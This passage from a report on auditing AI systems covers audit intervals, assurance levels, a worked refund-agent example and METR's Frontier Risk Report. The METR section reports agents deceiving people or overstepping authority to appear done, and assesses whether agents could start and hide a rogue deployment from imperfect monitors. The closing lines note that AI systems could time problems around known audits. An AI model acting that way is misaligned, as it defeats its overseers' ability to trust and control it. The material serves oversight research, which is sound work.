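Gomez and colleagues would also use annual audits for governance and stable controls, and automated checks where these can supply evidence cheaply. But they think half-yearly or quarterly audits best suit the model itself and the fastest-changing controls around it, because new capabilities and threats can quickly make a finding out of date.

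The difference arises because it matters both how fast something changes and whether the change leaves a record. The agent's settings can change in seconds, but software can record the change. Approvers' habits may slip over months without ever appearing in a log, so someone has to check how they are working. New attack methods spread quickly and leave no trace in the shop's data until someone uses them there, so the shop needs to follow published attacks closely or repeat its own attack tests often. Brundage and colleagues' scheme is a good default for changes that are slow or easy to record, but a weaker guide for fast changes that leave no record.

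### Whether evaluators should stay permanently

Charnock and colleagues argue that independent evaluators should work inside frontier developers continuously, and that periodic audits with event-triggered follow-up should be used only until this is feasible. An evaluator who already has access to the developer's offices and systems can examine a new tool when staff introduce it, start investigating an incident without negotiating a new contract, and check months later whether a repair still works. American regulators already station at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant and keep examiners permanently at the largest banks.

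The argument for a permanent presence is strong for the monitoring of internal AI agents, because developers change that monitoring constantly, so findings from a short visit soon go out of date. The argument is weaker where little changes. At a shop with one AI agent handling refunds, for example, periodic reviews would offer comparable assurance. Charnock and colleagues accept that a permanent presence would be hard to justify in such cases, though they expect them to be uncommon at frontier developers.

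The shortage of evaluators is probably the tightest constraint. Few organisations can do this work, and staff who move into a developer's office are not available for research or for testing other companies' models before release. Charnock and colleagues describe two small embedded assessments. One METR evaluator spent three weeks at Anthropic, and METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. These assessments show that inside access is possible and useful, but they were too short to show whether evaluators would still be finding important problems in their second year.

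Resident evaluators also pose a security risk, because they may overhear conversations or come across trade secrets unrelated to their work. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-managed laptops, restricted permissions, supervision and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. They point out that evaluators under these restrictions might pose less risk than employees, who may be able to move directly to a rival.

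A laptop policy is less able to prevent a loss of independence. Evaluators who share an office with the developer's staff for years may come to see problems as the developer does. To counter this, the proposal would have colleagues who are not embedded with the developer review the evaluators' findings periodically. The evaluators would also publish a detailed report at least every quarter. Both measures restore scheduled checks to an arrangement meant to replace them. That seems right, because evaluators with permanent access still have to choose what to examine, and a serious incident will usually take priority over the slow decline of an approval process. Setting a fixed date for re-examining that process would keep the review from being postponed indefinitely.

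### Eight faults in the refund agent

The figures in this illustrative example are invented. The shop's monitor covers daily refund totals and the agent's own settings. Staff start a review before any increase in permissions, before adopting an announced new model and after any serious complaint. Auditors come in March and September. Each fault begins in April or later and occurs without the others.

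| Fault | First check to find it | When | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers share a trick online, and daily refunds jump from $2,000 to $9,000 | Monitoring | The same day | The total passes the $5,000 alert level |
| A typing error changes the limit in the agent's settings from $100 to $1,000 | Monitoring | Within minutes | Software compares the settings with the approved version |
| At a planned limit of $250, the agent accepts poor evidence for expensive goods | Event-triggered review | Before launch | Reviewers test the agent at the new limit |
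| In 1 of 5,000 conversations, the agent reveals another customer's address | Event-triggered review | After a complaint | Refund totals look normal, and an audit sample of 300 conversations has only a 6% chance of including a case |
| Ten small prompt edits make the agent more lenient | Scheduled audit | September | Auditors compare the full test results with March |
| An update to the payment software removes the block on refunds above $100 | Scheduled audit | September | Auditors request $101; no earlier request had tested the block |
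| Staff stop reading the refund requests that they approve | Scheduled audit | September | Auditors plant requests that staff should reject |
| Alerts go to the mailbox of someone who has left the company | Scheduled audit | September | Auditors set off an alert and see whether anyone responds |

The faults were chosen to show how the checks differ, so the tally doesn't show how often each check would come first in practice. Some results would also change if faults coincided. For example, if the shop had the abandoned mailbox and the online trick at once, the $9,000 day would produce an alert that nobody read.

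Small changes to the set-up would also let other checks catch several faults now left to the audit. If the shop treated updates to its payment software as a trigger, a review could find the missing block in April. An automatic request for $101 every night would find it even sooner. A monitor on approval times could give early warning that staff had stopped reading, and a weekly test alert, like the one Srivastava's invented company runs, would expose the abandoned mailbox within days.

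The shop is more likely to think of these checks after an audit has found the faults. Once the shop has automated them, auditors who return to look only for the same problems will find little. Apart from repeating tests for comparison, they would do better to look for problems the shop has not yet thought to measure.

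## How one audit cycle is carried out

An audit cycle starts with choosing what to examine and ends with retesting whatever failed. Brundage and colleagues recommend that all frontier audits follow the same steps, so that people can compare results between companies and check the auditors' work. The shop can follow much the same steps for its refund agent.

### Scope, claims and recent changes

The auditors start by writing down claims that a test could prove wrong. "The refund agent is safe" is too vague, but they can test "The payment system blocks every refund above $100 that no employee has approved" in a morning. If a claim concerns a rate, such as how often the agent accepts a forged receipt, Srivastava says the auditors should set the highest acceptable rate before they see any results. Otherwise a team that finds a 7% error rate can decide that 8% was always tolerable. For the same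 reason, Brundage and colleagues recommend pre-registration, in which auditors record their questions, measures and criteria for success in advance.

This step is harder for developers of frontier models than for the shop. Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies rarely make structured safety claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. There is also no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. An auditor may therefore have to spend much of a first audit turning a company's general assurances into testable claims.

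The choice of scope can also mislead. Brundage and colleagues describe several ways in which an audit can be right about the part it examined and wrong about the company:

- Auditors examine the best-behaved product and miss a riskier internal tool.
- They test a copy whose settings differ from those of the live system.
- They check components separately when the danger lies in the combination.
- They find the public interface well defended while the servers that store the model are exposed.

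The shop's most likely mistake is testing an outdated copy of its AI system. Its auditors need a copy to avoid paying out real money, but that copy may still have last month's prompt. Comparing its settings with the live system's on the day of the test takes a few minutes.

Next, the auditors list what has changed since the last audit, including the model, prompt, tools, permissions, data, safeguards, suppliers and staff. Most of these changes will be in the shop's change log. The auditors should also compare the log with the actual settings, because a change nobody recorded probably wasn't reviewed either.

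The auditors use the list to decide which old results still hold. In Srivastava's scheme, each piece of evidence has a record of the components it depends on. A new model might invalidate the results of the forged-receipt test but not those of a test of the alert system. If nobody recorded what a result depends on, the auditors have to repeat the test after any change larger than a small patch.

### Access and trust

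An audit's conclusion depends on what the auditors could see and what they had to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this explicit.

| Level | Typical length | What auditors can examine | What they still take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through its API; some internal documents; key staff | Most of what the company tells them |
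| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Key systems in greater depth, with safeguards removed where useful; sample logs; decision records; staff from several departments | That the areas they sampled are typical, and that the company is not actively deceiving them |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, including their inner workings; training data; any process or decision | That the monitoring tools work, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent |
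| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this plus the computing hardware, with tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | That nobody has invented an evasion technique unknown to the inspectors |

An AAL-1 audit might find no sign, after three weeks of testing, that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. It would probably not reveal that staff ignore the written safety procedures. At AAL-2, auditors repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use, so they can catch carelessness and selective reporting. AAL-3 should catch most deliberate concealment. AAL-4 is for parties that do not trust each other at all, such as rival governments entering an agreement.

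Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They very roughly estimate that an AAL-2 audit would cost $1 million or more, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 several million dollars a year. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. They thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if heavy investment began soon.

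Wider access also puts more secrets at risk. Gomez and colleagues sort the information auditors might want into four kinds: organisation charts and policies; written procedures; interviews and incident records; and technical material such as logs and the model itself. Auditors who see only the documents can judge whether a control is well designed, but not whether it works. A company can protect its most sensitive material by having auditors read it in a "clean room", on isolated computers from which they can't copy anything. It can also limit how long they have access and how many queries they run. OpenAI set such limits when the evaluation group Apollo Research examined the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models.

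Brundage and colleagues propose that when a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

The shop's auditors need its logs, refund records and settings, a copy of the agent and a test account in the payment system. They also need permission to plant false refund requests. One manager has to know about these, but the approvers must not.

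### Tests that stay comparable

Auditors need to repeat a core set of tests unchanged, because otherwise they cannot tell whether a system has become safer. They also need a rotating set of fresh cases to catch memorisation, and new probes for threats that have appeared since the last audit.

For the shop, the core test set could be the 600 difficult refund cases described earlier. Repeating the same cases lets the auditors compare results case by case, which can reveal more than the totals. Suppose the agent pays out wrongly in 120 cases in March and 141 in September. From the totals alone, the auditors would expect chance to produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. Suppose also that 42 cases went from right to wrong and only 21 from wrong to right. If nothing had changed, a case that flipped would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 42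 to 21 would occur only about 1% of the time.

A fixed test becomes less reliable with use. The cases may leak into the data used to train the supplier's next model, or the shop's staff may keep adjusting the prompt until the agent passes those 600 cases. The auditors therefore write the rotating cases to the same specification as the core ones, but with new names, amounts and stories. If errors fall from 20% to 10% on the core cases but stay at 20% on the rotating ones, the agent has probably improved only on the core cases.

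Brundage and colleagues suggest two further protections. Auditors can put a distinctive string of text in their test files, which later helps show whether anyone has trained a model on them. Companies can also promise not to view, keep or train on the tests without the auditors' consent.

The auditors choose new probes based on the list of changes and on recent attacks, so the probes might cover store credit or a newly published form of prompt injection. They can add useful probes to the core test set at the next audit. The auditors should report the three groups of results separately, because if they reported only an overall pass rate, adding 100 hard new attacks would lower it even if the agent hadn't changed.

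#### Changes that break a trend

Audit results can also stop being comparable when the cases stay the same but the grading changes. Auditors with hundreds of conversations to mark often use a judge model, a language model that grades the agent's replies. Suppose the old judge found 120 errors in March and a newer one finds 150 in September. The agent may have become worse, or the new judge may be stricter. To find out, the auditors can have the new judge grade the saved March conversations. If it finds 144 errors, the comparable increase is only from 144 to 150, and most of the apparent decline came from the change of judge.

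This works only if the auditors saved the March conversations. They should also keep a sample graded by people. This lets them tell which judge is more accurate and gives them a fixed reference if the supplier withdraws the old judge.

Changing how the testers prompt the agent is harder to correct for, because it changes the agent's replies as well as the grades. If an attack works 5% of the time and each attempt is independent, testers who may try it five times will succeed at least once about 23% of the time (1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 0.23). If the auditors allowed one attempt in March and five in September, the agent would seem far more vulnerable even if it hadn't changed. Auditors can correct for this by running both versions in September, using the one-attempt result to continue the old trend and the five-attempt result to start a new one.

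The same overlap can link an old set of cases to its replacement. If September's agent fails 4% of the old cases and 10% of the new ones, the auditors know that the new cases are harder. Multiplying all the earlier figures by 2.5 to make one long trend would assume that failure rates on the two sets had always differed by that factor, which can't be established from a single comparison.

Capability tests need replacing most often. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the capabilities it tracks are also getting harder to measure. Once every model passes a capability test, the test no longer shows which model is more capable. A safeguard test can stay useful much longer, because a perfect score is the aim and any new failure is a warning.

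### People, records and alarms

The auditors then compare the shop's procedures with what staff actually do. They draw a random sample of real refunds and trace each one from the customer's first message to the payment. In interviews, they can ask an approver to talk through yesterday's cases, which reveals more than asking for a description of the policy. Gomez and colleagues cite audits at Boeing that found staff systematically failed to follow documented procedures.

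The auditors mix valid requests in with the false ones they plant, because an approver who rejected everything would catch every false one. Srivastava adds that approvers must have the power to block or reverse a payment, because without it the control fails however carefully they read.

In the alert drill, the auditors record how long someone takes to act. A few successful drills don't show that staff will reliably act in time. In Srivastava's invented example, staff intervene in time in all ten drills, but the 95% confidence interval for the success rate extends down to 69%.

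Safeguards can also fail together. Suppose the payment block fails 10% of the time and human approval fails 20%. If the failures were independent, both would fail 2% of the time. But if both rely on the same customer database, one fault there could defeat both. Unless the auditors have evidence that the failures are independent, they can conclude only that the joint failure rate is between 0% and 10%. Srivastava would test such safeguards under heavy load, during partial outages, and with the monitor down.

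Srivastava proposes grading each control by the evidence for it. A control gets the lowest grade if it merely exists, the next if someone has reviewed its design, the third if tests have met targets set in advance, and the highest if an independent party has verified those tests. If the shop had only a policy document for its approval step, that step would get the lowest grade.

### A 13-week calendar

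The amount of work depends on what the auditors examine. Gomez and colleagues rate model-level audits high for cost, disruption and how quickly the findings go out of date. They need scarce specialists and secure test equipment, and they can delay a release. System-level audits get a medium rating on all three, partly because ordinary IT auditors already have many of the skills. Governance-level audits, which consist mainly of interviews and document reviews, rate low on all three.

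An audit that combines the levels costs the most, but Gomez and colleagues expect its findings to go out of date slowly, because controls at one level can reveal or make up for a failure at another. The ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements. Their sample plan for a frontier developer allows 100 days to audit the tests for dangerous cyber capabilities, another 100 for the safety classifiers and 80 for incident response.

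The shop did not build its model, so its audit mostly covers the system and the people around it. In the calendar below, the cycle starts in early August so that the tests fall in September. The staff times are assumptions to make the arithmetic concrete.

| Week | Work | Auditors' days (assumed) | Shop staff's days (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agree the scope and write testable claims | 3 | 2 |
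| 2 | List changes and compare the log with the live settings | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | Arrange access, the test copy and the payment test account | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | Set pass marks, write fresh cases and choose new probes | 5 | 1 |
| 5–6 | Run the core, rotating and new tests | 12 | 3 |
| 7 | Sample refunds, interview staff and plant false requests | 6 | 5 |
| 8 | Test the payment block, alerts and escalation | 4 | 3 |
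| 9 | Write the draft report | 5 | 1 |
| 10 | Correct factual errors, issue the report and decide what to do | 2 | 3 |
| 11–12 | Fix the faults | 1 | 12 |
| 13 | Retest the fixes and update the records | 4 | 2 |
| **Total** | | **45** | **38** |

The shop would act on a serious fault immediately rather than wait until week 10. For example, if the auditors get a $5,000 refund through in week 5, somebody should disable the payment tool that day.

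### When to rotate the scope

A full audit every quarter would be unworkable on these assumptions. It would take 332 days of work a year, including 152 from the shop's own staff. If four people know the agent well enough to help, each would spend about one working day in six on audits. The cycle also fills the whole quarter, so the next audit would begin as soon as the last retest ended. The auditors would then judge fixes that had been in use for only a few days, with hardly any real refunds to sample.

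The shop could instead repeat a small core every quarter and examine one larger subject in depth each time. Suppose 20 of the 83 days go to work worth repeating, such as the change list, the core test set, an alert drill and a check on earlier fixes. The other 63 days divide evenly among four subjects: attacks on the agent, payments and permissions, human approval, and governance and suppliers. Each quarterly audit would then take about 36 days, or about 144 days a year, compared with 166 days for two full audits.

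The disadvantage is that auditors examine each subject closely only once a year. If approvers stop reading cases just after their audit, nobody may notice for almost twelve months. The shop can reduce this risk by planting a few false requests every quarter. It should also be free to change the order of subjects after an incident.

Internal auditors already vary how often they review each subject. According to Gomez and colleagues, they typically review moderate-risk areas only every 12 to 24 months and low-risk areas every 24 to 36 months. Repeating the same audit every quarter makes the most sense for a while after a serious failure, to confirm that the repair lasts.

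### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR has come closest to carrying out a periodic audit across several frontier developers. Its November 2025 progress report announced a plan to assess each company as a whole, at regular intervals, for the risk that people lose control of its AI systems (METR, 2025). METR would then combine the results into public reports on the industry.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the procedure for the pilot, which covered 16 February to 16 March. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text in which the models reason before answering. They also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public information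 METR could disclose. The public report appeared on 19 May.

METR assessed whether AI agents working inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission.

For its *Progress Report* (2026), METR assessed AI agents' capabilities using six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information from the companies. The agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

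To assess the agents' motives, METR looked mainly at real incidents and at cheating in its own tests, and gave little weight to staged demonstrations of bad behaviour. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their authority to finish the work or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain long-term power.

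The models' opportunity to behave harmfully depended on the companies' safeguards. The most advanced models still had to reason in words to do hard tasks, so monitoring that reasoning was likely to work. The companies' monitors had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but they varied in quality, as METR's test of Anthropic's monitors showed.

METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment in early 2026, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected these limits to weaken substantially in the following months.

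The conclusion is useful because it covers whole companies and sets an upper limit on the danger at a stated time. METR says its broad access let it omit caveats that earlier projects had needed. But the companies took part voluntarily, and METR made concessions to keep them involved. Any company could leave without public notice until it approved the use of its information, so readers can't know whether another company began and then withdrew.

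The companies could not veto the public report, but they could redact or anonymise facts about themselves. METR noted a redaction only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions. It admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgement. It was slow to object to redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that it considered hard to defend and peripheral. These admissions make the report more credible, but readers still can't tell which company had the weakest safeguards.

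The report also came out nine weeks after the assessment window ended. That is quick for a project with four companies and no established template, but it is a long delay for a conclusion that METR expected to change within months.

#### Since the pilot

METR tentatively planned a similar round for late 2026, but no second report on the four companies had appeared by early December, so there is still no trend to examine. METR had instead published a closer study of one of them. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own AI research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

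On the same day, 5 November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models was low as of 15 July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

A lighter review two weeks earlier had involved no redactions. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication. METR learned much more in the October assessment, but readers could check less of the reasoning. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the unredacted audit report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, and sending disputes about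 redactions to arbitration.

### What happens after a finding

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its scope, exclusions, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The company should have a chance to correct factual errors in the draft, and the auditors should record any remaining disagreement without letting the company rewrite the result.

Gomez and colleagues give an example of a single finding, in which a company deleted incident logs before anyone could investigate. The entry gives a risk rating, the problem, its likely effect, a recommendation, management's reply and the person responsible. For the shop, an entry might record that staff approved 8 of 20 planted requests, that a dishonest customer could get large refunds, and that the head of customer service has until 23 October to reduce each approver's workload.

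#### Restricting or withdrawing the system

After a test, the company still has to decide what to do with the system. Srivastava lists five options: deploy it, restrict it, refer the matter to a higher authority, fix the fault before extending use, or stop. In the worked example, none of the first 25 attempts at an over-limit refund succeeds. But the true failure rate could still be almost 14%, above the 10% maximum the company had set, so the claim remains unresolved. After the company adds an independent check on payments, the 60 further attempts described earlier lower the upper limit on the failure rate to 6%, which is enough for a restricted trial.

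Even then, the imaginary company lets the agent handle only 5% of customer requests, for 30 days. The company has an absolute rule against unauthorised refunds, but no evidence from live use that the agent follows it. The cap limits how many customers are exposed but doesn't protect those customers, so Srivastava also requires a tested control that blocks the particular route to harm.

The restriction has to suit the fault. If the agent is too generous, the shop could lower the agent's limit so that people approve more of the refunds. If the approvers aren't reading the cases, lowering the limit would make matters worse, and the shop should suspend large refunds or give them to another team.

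Srivastava also suggests default responses to bad findings. If the system has caused serious harm, the company stops it pending a review. If an important control fails a retest, the company refers the matter to more senior staff, and also stops the system if that control was the only barrier. Repeated near misses lead to repairs. With these rules, a junior employee doesn't have to decide alone whether to switch off a profitable product, though someone still has to decide what counts as serious.

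Charnock and colleagues propose that frontier developers make one senior employee responsible for responding to the auditors. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company would also publish a list of the recommendations it intends to adopt, with a plan for adopting them, and report its progress periodically.

#### Fixing and retesting

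Fixes also need testing. In Srivastava's example, an independent reviewer repeats the original attack but also tries legitimate requests, reruns older tests and holds an alert drill, because a repair can break something else. For serious faults, the people who made the repair may not approve it. The company also has to change its future tests in response to the failure. The shop could add the trick that fooled the agent to its core test set.

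METR (2026) followed a similar sequence with a document. It reviewed Anthropic's 11 February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by the company's model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then revised the report, and METR reviewed the new version and described how its two reviews differed. Rechecking a revised document is easier than rechecking a system, because a system has to keep working after the reviewer has left.

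The organization needs one list of audit findings, each with an owner and a due date. The next audit should begin with that list, including the items marked as complete. Overdue fixes should go to the board automatically, so that nobody has to decide whether to report a colleague.

#### Expiry and automatic downgrading

A clean finding should not stay valid indefinitely. Srivastava gives each result a review date and, if necessary, a firm expiry date, so that permission to operate can't outlast the evidence behind it. The suggested maximum is 90 days where the consequences are serious and the controls or evidence are weak, 180 days for somewhat less urgent cases, and a year for the rest.

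A material change can end the period early. Suppose a result depends critically on the shop's payment software. After a small patch, someone confirms that the result still holds. After a minor update, the shop repeats the test by a set deadline, and until then it can rely on the old result for current use but not to raise the refund limit. A major change cancels the result, and the claim becomes unresolved again.

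Brundage and colleagues would treat whole certificates similarly, attaching a warning or automatically downgrading them until someone has reviewed the change. They point out that information security and aviation already have versions of this. In aviation, for example, an organisation must apply to amend its approval if a change means it no longer meets the approval's conditions.

This will be harder for AI, because changes are more frequent and their effects can be gradual. If every edit triggers a downgrade, people will stop paying attention to the warnings, but if the threshold is too high, important changes won't trigger one. An unannounced change by the supplier would not trigger a downgrade at any threshold.

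All these expiry schemes are proposals that nobody has validated empirically. Srivastava describes the periods and rules as illustrative defaults, not values derived from data. Nobody knows how much work it would take to keep such records up to date for many systems.

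## How to choose the interval between audits

Srivastava's review periods of 90, 180 and 365 days are only defaults, and a company might want to calculate its own. Maintenance engineers have had a way to do this since the 1960s for equipment that can fail unnoticed, such as a standby generator. They need to know what an inspection costs, how often new faults start, and how much harm a fault does while undetected. AI companies can rarely estimate the last two with confidence, but the calculation still shows what would justify a shorter interval.

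### How long a problem goes unnoticed

Suppose audits take place every T days, problems start at random times, and every audit finds every problem. Each problem then goes undetected for between 0 and T days, depending on when it starts. Every duration in that range is equally likely, so the mean is T/2. With quarterly audits, T is 91 days and the mean is about 46 days.

If auditors report a fault D days after their examination, the mean detection delay is T/2 + D. METR's Frontier Risk Report came out nine weeks after its assessment window closed. Quarterly audits with the same lag would have a mean detection delay of about 109 days, including 63 days of waiting for the report. Cutting a day from D shortens the mean delay twice as much as cutting a day from T, so a company with slow reports should probably speed them up before it pays for more audits.

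Real audits miss things. Suppose each audit finds an existing problem with probability p, regardless of what earlier audits found. On average it then takes 1/p audits to find the problem. The first of these comes after T/2 days on average, and each of the other 1/p − 1 adds T days:

T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2)

For T = 91 days and p = 0.7, this gives about 85 days, before adding D. Some problems last much longer than average, since 9% remain undetected after two audits and about 3% after three.

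### Weighing the cost of audits against the harm

If an audit costs c and takes place every T years, the company spends c/T a year on audits. Suppose λ new problems start each year, and each does harm at a rate of h a year until someone finds it. With perfect audits, the harm comes to λhT/2 a year, so the total is:

c/T + λhT/2

The reporting time adds λhD, which is the same for any interval and so doesn't affect the choice. As T grows, the cost of audits falls and the harm rises. The total is lowest where its derivative, −c/T² + λh/2, equals zero:

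T = √(2c/(λh))

A textbook chapter on maintenance, *Inspection Policies*, derives this formula as an approximation to a model that Barlow and Proschan published in 1965. The chapter notes that the formula has the same form as a classic rule for ordering stock, which weighs the cost of placing an order against the cost of storing goods.

A large retailer's AI agent handles far more money than the shop's. An audit costs $200,000, two new problems start each year, and each unnoticed problem does about $8,800 of harm a day, or $3.2 million a year. The best interval is √(400,000/6,400,000) = 0.25 years, or three months. The table shows the annual costs in millions of dollars, first with audits alone and then with other checks that catch 75% of problems immediately.

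| Interval | Cost of audits | Harm, audits alone | Total, audits alone | Harm, with other checks | Total, with other checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 2.40 | 0.27 | 2.67 | 0.07 | 2.47 |
| Three months | 0.80 | 0.80 | **1.60** | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Six months | 0.40 | 1.60 | 2.00 | 0.40 | **0.80** |
| One year | 0.20 | 3.20 | 3.40 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The interval doesn't have to be exact. One that is up to 30% too long or too short raises the total cost by about 6% at most, and one twice or half as long as the best raises it by 25%. But a retailer that has no other checks and holds only the yearly audit some laws require would pay more than twice what it would at the best interval.

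Barlow and Proschan's model gives a different interval because it follows a single system until an audit finds its first failure. With the retailer's figures, its exact solution is 84 days instead of 91, a difference too small to matter when the inputs are guesses.

The formula suggests fewer audits for the shop, whose full audit takes 83 days of work. If a day of work costs $1,000, a typical hidden fault wastes $300 a day, and two such faults appear each year, the formula gives an interval of about ten months. Auditing yearly instead of half-yearly would save the shop roughly $28,000 a year, counting only audit work and wasted refunds. If the audits also protect customers' addresses, the harm from a fault is greater and the interval should be shorter.

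### When another check would find the problem first

If other checks immediately catch 75% of the retailer's problems, only half a problem a year is left for the audits to find. The best interval becomes √(400,000/1,600,000), or half a year, twice as long as before. In general, if other checks immediately catch a share q of the problems, the best interval grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − q).

For companies that rent a model, a good way to raise q is to test the model whenever the supplier announces a change, as Facchini recommends. Many of their problems will start on that day rather than at a random time.

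Other checks often take a while to find a problem. *Inspection Procedures when Failure Symptoms Are Delayed* models a system whose failures become apparent only after a delay, unless an inspection finds them first. In the simplest version, every problem comes to light by itself after s years, so the harm without audits is λhs a year. With audits at the best interval, audits and harm together cost √(2cλh) a year, which equals λh times that interval. Audits are therefore worth their cost only if s is longer than the best interval.

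If customers' complaints exposed each of the retailer's problems within three months, no schedule of audits would pay for itself. In the Claude Code case, Anthropic found and fixed all three faults within seven weeks of the first change. The case for scheduled audits therefore depends on problems that would otherwise stay hidden for a long time, such as approvers who no longer read the requests. The choice of interval depends more on how common these problems are than on the total number of faults.

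### Audits that miss problems

Industrial experience gives little reason to expect audits to find every problem. Wang's *Delay Time Modelling* reports that hardly any of the field's case studies supported the assumption that inspections find every defect.

If each audit finds a problem with probability p, the mean wait is T(1/p − 1/2), and the best interval becomes:

T = √(2c/(λh)) × √(p/(2 − p))

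*Some approximate inspection policies for a system with imperfect inspections* (Rodrigues Dias, 1990) derives this correction. For p = 0.7, it shortens the retailer's interval from 91 days to about 67.

With p = 0.7, correcting the interval lowers the retailer's total cost only from about $2.29 million a year to $2.18 million. With perfect audits, it would be $1.6 million. The retailer would do better to pay up to about $371,000 for an audit that missed nothing than to hold more of the $200,000 ones. Such thorough audits may not exist at that price, but a company should consider improving its audits before adding more.

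When audits can miss problems, the first interval should be longer than the rest, according to a 1982 proof by Sengupta that Rodrigues Dias cites. This makes sense because the system starts out sound, whereas a clean result from a fallible audit leaves some doubt. But equal intervals are much easier to plan around, and they cost less than 6% more than the best schedule in every case that Rodrigues Dias calculated.

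The more serious difficulty is that audits may miss the same problems every time. Suppose again that audits find 70% of problems, but that the tests can't detect the other 30% at all. Three audits would miss only 3% of problems if misses were random, but here 30% would get past any number of audits. The retailer should therefore base its interval on only the detectable 70%, which gives about 109 days. The same 70% detection rate can justify an interval shorter than the original 91 days if misses are random, or longer if the audits always miss the same kinds of problem.

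A company can check whether repeating an audit helps by having two teams audit the same system separately. If each team finds faults that the other missed, repetition helps, as it clearly did in the experiment on Rust code described earlier. If both teams miss a planted fault, they need a different test.

### Problems that give a warning

In Barlow and Proschan's model, harm begins as soon as a fault occurs, and only an inspection reveals the fault. Wang considers the model suitable for equipment such as fire extinguishers. The shop's payment block is similar because nobody notices it has stopped working until someone requests an oversized refund.

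Other faults are detectable before they do any harm. A worn part may vibrate for weeks before the machine breaks down, and an inspector who comes during those weeks can prevent the breakdown. Engineers call this warning period the delay time. Christer introduced the idea for buildings in 1976, and *Delay Time Models of Industrial Inspection Maintenance Problems* (Christer and Waller, 1984) extended it to industrial plant.

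In Wang's worked example, a plant develops two defects a day, and a defect takes about a month on average to cause a breakdown. Each breakdown and each inspection stops the plant for 30 minutes, and inspections find 70% of the defects present. The plant loses the least time if it inspects about once a week.

The same reasoning applies to the shop's approvers. Suppose they stop reading requests, and dishonest customers take two months to notice. If audits always detect the lapse, a half-yearly audit catches it before customers notice in a third of cases, a quarterly one in two thirds, and one every two months in all of them. For this kind of problem, the shop should compare the audit interval with the time between a lapse and the harm it leads to, which it might estimate from past incidents.

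### When the inputs are uncertain

Very different risks can have the same average rate of harm. The retailer's $3.2 million a year could be a steady loss of $8,800 a day, or it could be a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a disaster that costs $3.2 billion. The formula gives the same interval for both, but the retailer might not survive the disaster. If harms are heavy-tailed, with a few extreme events accounting for most of the total, past incidents will also tend to understate the average, because the worst event has probably not happened yet.

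Srivastava therefore keeps expected loss separate from the loss in a severe but plausible scenario, and doesn't let a good result on one offset a bad result on the other. The textbook chapter describes a way to set an interval without estimating the loss from a disaster. For a standby generator, for example, engineers can choose the longest interval that keeps the chance that it will be broken during a power cut below a set limit.

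The shop could do this for its payment block. Suppose the block fails about once every five years. With an audit every T years, the block would be broken without anyone knowing for about T/10 of the time. To keep that below 1%, the shop must test the block at least once every five weeks, approximately. That is too often for a full audit, but the automatic nightly request for $101 suggested earlier would easily meet it.

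The rate of new problems is also hard to estimate, partly because companies can count only the problems they find. Suppose the retailer's audits find nothing for two years. Even if they missed nothing, the true rate could be as high as 1.5 problems a year, at 95% confidence. At that rate the best interval would be about three and a half months, so the clean record wouldn't justify a switch to yearly audits. However, the best interval varies with the inverse square root of the rate, so an error in the rate causes a smaller error in the interval. If the retailer's estimate is a quarter of the true rate, its interval will be twice as long as it should be, which raises the total cost by 25%.

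*Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* includes a minimax schedule, which makes the worst possible outcome as mild as it can be, for cases where the probability of failure is unknown. When the failure rate is known but changes over time, the paper's approach implies that the frequency of checks should be proportional to the square root of that rate. If problems start four times as often in the months after a launch, the company should audit twice as often during those months.

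All these calculations assume that nobody times a problem around the audit dates. That assumption is reasonable for machine parts that wear out, but less so for people or AI systems that know the schedule.

### How many tests an audit needs

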